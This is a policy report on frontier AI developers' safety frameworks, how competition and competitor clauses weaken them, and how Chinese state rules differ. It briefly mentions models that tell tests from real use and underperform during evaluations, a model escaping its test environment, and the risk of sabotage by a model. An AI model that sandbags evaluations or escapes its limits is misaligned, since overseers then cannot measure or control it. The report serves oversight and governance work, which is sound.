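# Safety commitments of frontier AI developers and how competition affects them

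## What a safety framework is and why a developer can be a source of risk

A safety framework is a document in which a company that trains advanced AI models states which severe dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them in a model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Two years later, thirteen companies and institutes had one, and California has since passed a law requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

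Frontier developers are companies or institutes that train models at or near the highest current capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed figure for size or computing power, so a company whose models stop improving can drop out of the group as others advance. In late 2026 the main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Microsoft and Amazon. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, and France has Mistral.

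Regulators, insurers, large customers and board members have two separate reasons to worry about a frontier AI developer. One is security risk, the chance that its models do harm. The other is competitive risk, the chance that its conduct changes how other developers behave or whether they can compete at all. Safety frameworks deal mostly with security risk.

### How the rule works

Most frameworks center on an if-then rule. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer waits until they are ready. The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold. The protections are called safeguards, and they include refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including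 by training away its refusals.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one example, the risk that a chatbot could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

1. **Test.** The developer measures how much help the model gives with that kind of work.
2. **Threshold.** The model crosses the line if it could give a malicious novice a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The imagined novice has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise.
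3. **Safeguard.** Past that line, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.
4. **Decision.** A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice that probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

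Most of the difficulty is in the first step. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they produce a weapon. Developers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless organism, but these are slow and expensive, so the usual test is a set of biology or chemistry questions. Answering questions is easier than guiding a real project, so a low score is good evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but a high score doesn't establish whether the model has reached it. A careful developer leaves a margin for error by adding safeguards when a model gets close to the threshold.

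In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter set of protections while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites the episode as a sign of how hard it is for a company to assess even its own model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The working rule had become to add safeguards if the developer could not show that the model lacked the ability. This is more cautious than the textbook version, but it depends heavily on the developer's willingness to admit what it does not know.

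The rule can fail at any of the four steps. A model that looks harmless in testing may prove much more capable with different prompts, further training or extra tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that some have underperformed during evaluations in experiments, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Some frameworks also lack parts of the if-then rule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to draw out a model's full ability during testing. The three without thresholds, from Cohere, Naver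 and Nvidia, don't clearly state what would trigger the responses they describe. The frameworks also cover different dangers. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, whereas Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

### From one framework to thirteen

Anthropic's first framework took effect on 19 September 2023. The company wrote it with advice from ARC Evals, which later became METR, and based its structure on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms, so more dangerous models required stricter handling. The framework aimed to prevent catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2023) also promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability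 to follow the safety procedures.

Governments then tried to get more developers to adopt the practice. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China.

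Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets fairly demanding requirements for these frameworks. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and to make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. In the extreme case, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them. Signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and may withhold details when publishing them would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

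Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign in Seoul (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. The twenty did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen published frameworks by October 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories had kept their promise to publish one, and most of those twelve were American. The thirteenth framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, which had not signed. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six of the other eight signatories (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

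The table shows this record alongside later grades for quality from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and the panel grades severely.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Framework by October 2025 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
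|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | C |
| Meta | May 2024 | Yes | C- |
| xAI | May 2024 | Yes | D |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Yes | Not graded |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Yes | Not graded |
| Z.ai | May 2024 | No | D- |
| Alibaba | Not signed | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | F |
| Moonshot | Not signed | No | Not graded |
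| MiniMax | February 2025 | No | Not graded |
| Mistral | May 2024 | No | F |

Publishing a safety framework does not guarantee a good rating. xAI has published one but scored only a little above Z.ai and Alibaba, which still had none in July 2026. The institute notes that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The frameworks also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, four of them dated between February and May 2026, so anyone relying on a promise has to check which version contains it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments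 had a lasting replacement. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but it helps less if a developer can rewrite its framework first.

### Security risk and competitive risk

Security risk reaches the outside world in three ways. The most familiar is misuse, where someone uses the model to do harm. Anthropic's Mythos illustrates how much harm misuse could do. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance, with some runs costing under $50.

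The second route is theft of the weights. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers do nothing once a thief runs the model elsewhere. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, chooses to give up the same protections in exchange for benefits to researchers and users that can be large. Others can also copy a model without taking its weights through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. The copy may pick up much of the ability but few of the safeguards.

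The third route is unauthorised action by the model itself, such as escaping its developer's test environment. In 2023, Anthropic distinguished between harm that comes from using a model and harm that comes from merely possessing one. The second kind includes harm from theft and escape. A developer that has released nothing can therefore be a serious risk, and an insurer who looks only at products on sale will miss that risk.

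A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can look there for signs that the developer followed its framework. A safety incident is an event in which a model, its weights or its use causes harm or escapes the limits that the developer set. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident more narrowly, requiring a consequence such as injury, property loss or disruption to infrastructure. The wider definition is better for judging a developer, because an assessor can still learn a good deal about the developer's controls from an escape that hurt nobody.

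Competitive risk arises from the pressure companies put on one another. Testing and safeguards take time and money, and much of the harm they prevent would have fallen on third parties. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pressure between countries. This concern dates to the first framework, in which Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

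Many developers have since moved to assessing marginal risk, the risk that a model adds over some baseline. The baseline might be a world with only search engines and textbooks, or the models that rivals already offer. Williams and colleagues interpret at least six of the thirteen frameworks as referring to rivals' models in this way. A passage that makes a developer's duties depend on what other developers do is called a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues argue that such clauses could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone, either in one sudden drop or through many small reductions that each look harmless.

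Competition can also raise safety standards. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and staff. The Carnegie Endowment hoped that developers who could not release powerful models without strong safeguards would start competing to develop those safeguards. How often either happens is an empirical question, and the weakened pause pledges of 2026 are evidence against the optimistic view.

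The other competitive risk is that developers use safety rules to exclude rivals. A developer can support a rule because it is sound, because rivals will struggle to meet it, or for both reasons. Fixed costs such as outside audits burden small companies more than large ones, and a ban on releasing the weights of capable models would most hurt companies whose business is open-weight models. Companies that act on safety first may also get more say in how regulators write the rules, which Williams and colleagues list as a commercial advantage. Showing that a given rule is a pretext would also require knowing who pushed for it, whom it burdens, and whether a cheaper rule would have protected the public equally well.

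It helps to separate the risk a model poses from the risk its developer poses, because reducing one can increase the other. Tightly restricting access to a powerful model makes misuse less likely but may also entrench the company that holds it. A developer that weakens a safeguard after a rival has done so may add little risk through its own model but give a third company an excuse to do the same.

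### What an assessor has to find out

Someone judging a particular developer needs answers to these questions, and the earlier ones help with the later.

1. What has the developer bound itself to do, and what has it left to its own discretion?
2. If it is a Chinese company, which of its duties come from the state and not from its own documents?
3. If it releases weights that it can never recall, what did it establish beforehand?
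4. Do any of its duties weaken when a rival behaves worse, and could it actually verify the rival's behaviour?
5. Did competition change the timing or the safeguards of a specific release?
6. How well does it protect its weights from theft and its models from copying?
7. When something went wrong, how quickly did it notice, whom did it tell, and what did it change?
8. Which of its claims can an outsider check?
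9. Could it slow down together with its rivals, and who would gain if it did?

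## Reading a US developer's framework to find what it binds the company to do

A safety framework often runs to about twenty pages, and only some of its sentences bind the company. The rest explain, predict or recommend. An assessor has to find the sentences that the company could later turn out to have broken. Six questions help:

1. Which risks does the framework cover?
2. What ability counts as reaching the threshold, and compared with what baseline?
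3. What must the company do when a model gets there?
4. Does that duty begin before the company uses the model internally, or only before release?
5. Who decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough?
6. Who can change the text, and with how much notice?

What a framework binds a company to do depends on the version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, but was still using it to rate models on 1 September, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

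### Which document has legal force

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework but attaches lighter duties to it. Its bar is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document repeats the older one's biological thresholds almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development at the higher threshold. It also covers internally used models only "in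 some cases".

OpenAI designates this second document, which doesn't include the promise to halt, as its framework under California's law. The state requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and that requirement applies most clearly to this document, so the promise to halt seems to remain voluntary. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with statutory duties in separate compliance documents, so anyone asking what a regulator could enforce has to read those too.

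### Which risks count

OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. The measurability requirement matters most to an assessor because it can exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI also keeps a list of abilities that it only researches, including help with nuclear weapons and deliberate underperformance in tests.

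Version 2 also removed persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing and noted that version 1 had a Critical threshold for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

Anthropic's main table has four rows: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. It has no row for cyberattacks, even though the company's Mythos model can hack. Anthropic can still analyse cyber risk in its reports, but this policy sets no threshold for it. A company that sells cyber insurance would therefore learn little from the policy about its main concern.

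Google's list is broader in that it includes harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Version 3.1 merged the categories for misalignment and AI research, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026).

### Help with biological weapons in three frameworks

All three developers have a threshold for help with biological weapons, which makes it a good one to trace.

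| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential | "High": meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating known threats | A "tracked" level below the critical one, new in April 2026 |
| Higher threshold | Can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need to create a novel weapon with effects like COVID-19's or worse | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the whole engineering process without a human | "Critical" level; in the September 2025 version, roughly, help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
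| Baseline | AI models of 2023, for the higher threshold | Tools of 2021, for the lower threshold | Reference scenarios (September 2025 version) |
| Duty at the lower threshold | Keep filters, vetted access, testing and security at least as strong as now | Misuse safeguards before release, plus security controls | Closer tracking |
| Duty at the higher threshold | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Internal approval of a written safety case before broad release |
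| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance body |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are close enough that one model would probably cross both at about the same time. The fixed baselines are a strength because a comparison with the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023 doesn't become easier to pass when a rival releases something dangerous.

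The companies' duties differ much more at the highest thresholds. OpenAI's instruction to halt development is the strongest duty in the table, and an outsider could, at least in principle, tell whether the company had obeyed it. Anthropic's plan at its higher threshold is mostly to do more of what it already does. Google's duty depends on the safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarises the rule as requiring approval by a designated internal body before broad deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its assessments end in explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* that Google has also raised its security standard for three types of dangerous capability.

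Rules for internal use also differ. Under its framework, OpenAI must have security controls in place while developing a model rated High for biology, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before giving outsiders access. For a model rated High for cyberattacks, OpenAI must also add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model is rated Critical in any category, OpenAI has duties during development, whether or not it plans a release.

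Anthropic's policy has no separate biological check before employees start using a model. Its duty to report on unreleased models depends on misalignment and automated research. The analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic finds that such a model poses significantly greater risk than earlier ones, and the model may already be in use by then. Google's September 2025 revision extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments, but only for its AI research thresholds.

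### Commitments, public goals and recommendations

Anthropic labels the commitments, public goals and recommendations in its policy, which makes the policy useful for learning the difference. A commitment is something the company undertakes to do, and outsiders can point to a breach if it doesn't. A public goal is a target the company announces and reports progress on, but may miss. A recommendation describes what developers in general should do, and the company may not promise to do it alone.

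The main table has one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for its recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", whereas earlier versions of the framework ruled out training or releasing a model without adequate safeguards. On novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could reliably get around safeguards or cause catastrophe with stolen weights. For itself, it promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones, over a wider range of uses. Quoting the industry column as Anthropic's promise therefore overstates what the company has committed to do.

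The column of company plans contains both commitments and forecasts. For known weapons, Anthropic commits to a minimum when it says it "will maintain or improve" its protections, with filters at least as robust as its first generation of classifiers. A few lines later, it says it also expects to meet the industry standard but cannot guarantee it, so that statement is a forecast.

**Public goals.** Anthropic lists its public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for such discoveries. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal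 as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran between April and September. The goal is useful evidence of effort, and its date and basis for comparison make it more informative than many commitments. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and missing the deadline would not have required it to hold back a model. The company promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because it failed to reach it.

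The **Risk Reports** contain more of the policy's real commitments. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose where Anthropic has removed material from the public version. Anthropic also commits to saying when it thinks its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

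Describing a safeguard in a Risk Report does not by itself bind Anthropic to keep it. The company promises either to follow the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but its firm duty is disclosure. A customer who relies on a particular filter should ask for it in the contract.

**External review.** Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to assess the conclusions. A report on a less capable model doesn't require one, even if it is heavily redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints part of its board, can also request a review.

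When a review happens, its terms are fairly good. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve them, and between them they see the whole report with only legally necessary redactions. They may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. But the review comes late, because reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, around the time it goes to the board and the Trust. They then have 30 days to comment. A damning review could embarrass the company but would not automatically stop a release. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

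About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures. By design, the check does not cover the quality of the resulting decisions.

### Who decides and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final judgment on each Risk Report and on the training or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models.

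OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, that reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate can reject the recommendation. An appendix says leadership can also decide without the group taking part, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, but how well this check works depends on how quickly the board hears of a disputed release.

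Google added a governance section in version 3.1 of its framework. According to the outside analysis of that version, the section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

An assessor should also find out which part of the company the testers belong to, since a reorganisation can change their independence even if the framework's text stays the same. Darth Sahara (2026) reported on a Russian technology site, in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, that about 90 Google specialists who assess Gemini's risks were due to move in September 2026 from DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

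The rules for changing the text are loose at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's board must approve amendments after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes each new version with a list of changes, but it can do so as late as the day the version takes effect. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel biological weapons in the May 2026 version and revised the threshold for automated research in both the April and July versions. It explains each change, often reasonably, but it is changing the thresholds while its models approach them.

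OpenAI's leadership approves changes to the Preparedness Framework on the advisory group's recommendation. The legal department runs the process for changing the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for material changes within 30 days *after* making them. An outside party that relies on either company's framework should save a copy of the version it is relying on and ask to be notified of amendments.

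### Recognising weak wording

A reader can test almost any sentence in a framework by asking what event would prove that the company had broken it. If no event would, the sentence isn't much of a commitment.

The most common reason a commitment fails the test is that it doesn't state a level of assurance. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, but it doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be or how sure anyone must be of it. The framework has pages of example safeguards, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that without a level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic's recommendations have the same problem because their standard is a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic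 acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

Another weakness is that developers grade their own tests. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold, which is good practice, but its advisory group then makes a "holistic" judgment on all the evidence and can conclude that a high-scoring model is still below the threshold. OpenAI arranges outside testing if it thinks the release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

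Developers can open this process to outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot that places assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company. This is a real improvement on self-assessment, but version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not oblige OpenAI to continue the pilot.

Verbs such as "expect", "aim" and "intend" are also reasons to doubt that a statement is binding. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026 and rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks two weeks later. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

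Reading a framework this way shows what a company has promised, which can be a poor guide to what it does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework mentioned such monitoring only as an example. An assessor can use weak wording to identify the protections a company could drop without breaching its framework, and ask about those again.

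### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

METR found capability thresholds in all four of these companies' frameworks. The 2025 versions are shorter than the three frameworks above and differ mainly in what triggers a duty.

Meta asked whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe could not happen without the model. Meta would stop development at the critical risk level and withhold the model from release at the high level. These responses are strict, but the trigger is hard to reach because the same dangerous help may be available elsewhere.

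xAI did what critics ask of OpenAI and used numbers. It would release a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. Outsiders could check those figures if they had the tests. But a model that lies 40% of the time would pass, so precise wording can still set a low standard.

Microsoft rated each dangerous ability from low to critical and required safeguards to bring the risk down to medium or below before release. Its executives then weighed the remaining risk against the benefits. Amazon's main duty was not to deploy a model past a threshold without "appropriate" safeguards. That word leaves the same gap as "sufficiently minimize".

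### The developers' case for flexible rules

Developers reply that they tried rigid rules and found them unworkable. Anthropic has published the most evidence for this. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed its failures. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had replaced some of the tests named in the policy with ones it considered better. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin between the current model and the threshold, because nobody knew how to measure such a margin with confidence.

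Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. It extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had pushed staff to test often rather than well. It later stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future models, having found such lists "overly rigid". OpenAI reports a similar experience. Its first framework measured safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by August 2026 OpenAI considered that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

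The reply is persuasive about methods but much less so about outcomes. A test written in 2023 may be uninformative about a model built in 2026, and a company that runs it only to stay compliant is wasting time it could spend on a better test. But a developer can leave its methods open and still commit to a result, such as keeping the chance of serious help to a novice below a stated level, with an outside body to judge whether it has succeeded. Anthropic moved in that direction in 2024, when it replaced detailed safeguards with required results. In 2026 it turned many of the required results into recommendations, and the main reason it gave was that other developers might not follow them. The failures of 2024 do little to support this argument, which is about competition.

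Fixed rules also make it clear when a company has missed a commitment, a benefit the developers' account leaves out. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its policy had specified three months.

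## Judging Chinese developers, whose duties come largely from the state

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have published almost nothing in the way of safety frameworks, but they have many safety duties. Most of these come from the state, and the binding ones mainly concern the content their models produce.

China's legal duties, official guidance and company pledges cover quite different risks, so even a strict state may not have checked for the dangers that American frameworks cover.

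| Layer | Force | Severe risks it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, security assessment and labelling | Law | Few directly; the focus is forbidden content | Models in internal use, loss of control, weights that people download abroad |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | Official guidance | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; misuse of open models | A duty on any particular company to stop |
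| AI Industry Alliance commitments | Voluntary pledge by 17 companies | Severe threats that a company's own testers find | A level of danger at which a company must hold a model back |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, from one laboratory and a safety organisation | Cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control | Any company that hasn't adopted it |

### Binding rules

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in China. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

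According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the main motive for these rules has been control of politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser motives. Registration is therefore good evidence that a company has worked to prevent forbidden speech, but weak evidence about whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. The rules also apply only to public services, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without triggering them.

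Chinese law on AI is changing, though slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that the country's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a provider is liable for harm from generative software only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Courts could plausibly look to official guidance when deciding what counts as fault, which would give that guidance more weight than its formal status suggests.

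### Official guidance

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It resembles an American company's framework in name only. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as a toolbox of risks, principles and countermeasures, not hard law.

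Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer found that it went much further than its predecessor on catastrophic risks. The drafters recommend keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. To prevent loss of control, they recommend human control at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory described the change to China Daily (2025) as a move from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

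Its treatment of open-weight models is much thinner. It acknowledges that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but its only remedy is for developers and others to assess the spread of security flaws more thoroughly. Version 2.0 also grades risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale, but these grades are still far from an American-style capability threshold.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* followed in September 2026. Its preface raises two newer dangers: cyberattacks that AI makes larger and more automated, and AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can predict or control. The framework has a new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, and a set of guidelines for companies that develop models.

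None of this binds a company directly. But in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about version 3.0, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against. Guidance can also turn into standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and invited organisations to help write a risk-grading standard ten days after version 2.0. Some content-labelling standards have already taken effect. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

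An assessor should therefore treat the guidance as a forecast of future duties, and should not credit a company with circuit breakers just because TC260 recommends them.

### Voluntary pledges

The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinates the main set of company pledges, which 17 Chinese companies have joined, according to China Daily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared these pledges with the Seoul commitments and found similar language. In both, companies promise to have testers attack their models in search of severe threats, to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and to create internal structures for security. Carnegie's list of shared promises doesn't include the strictest part of the Seoul text, the duty to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model.

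Compliance is hard to check, and Chinese signatories have a poor record on the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of the alliance's commitments.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Chinese document closest to an American framework. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory also published results from its own tests of frontier risks. Chinese researchers can therefore write an if-then framework and test against it, but this framework does not bind any of the five companies that sell the leading models.

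### What the five companies have published

Z.ai is the best example because its conduct changed within one summer. By December 2025 it had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, but it had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

On 16 June 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and described it as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It reported no results for hacking ability, for resistance to attacks on agents or for safeguards, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) points out. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models.)

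Two months later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The weights were public by 22 October, when EconoTimes published *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

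Although Z.ai had no published if-then rule, it made an if-then decision when it found a dangerous ability, disclosed it and delayed the release. Outsiders learned how long the delay would last, but not which test result would have extended it or stopped the release. Even a weakly worded American framework gives an assessor something to compare a developer's decision with.

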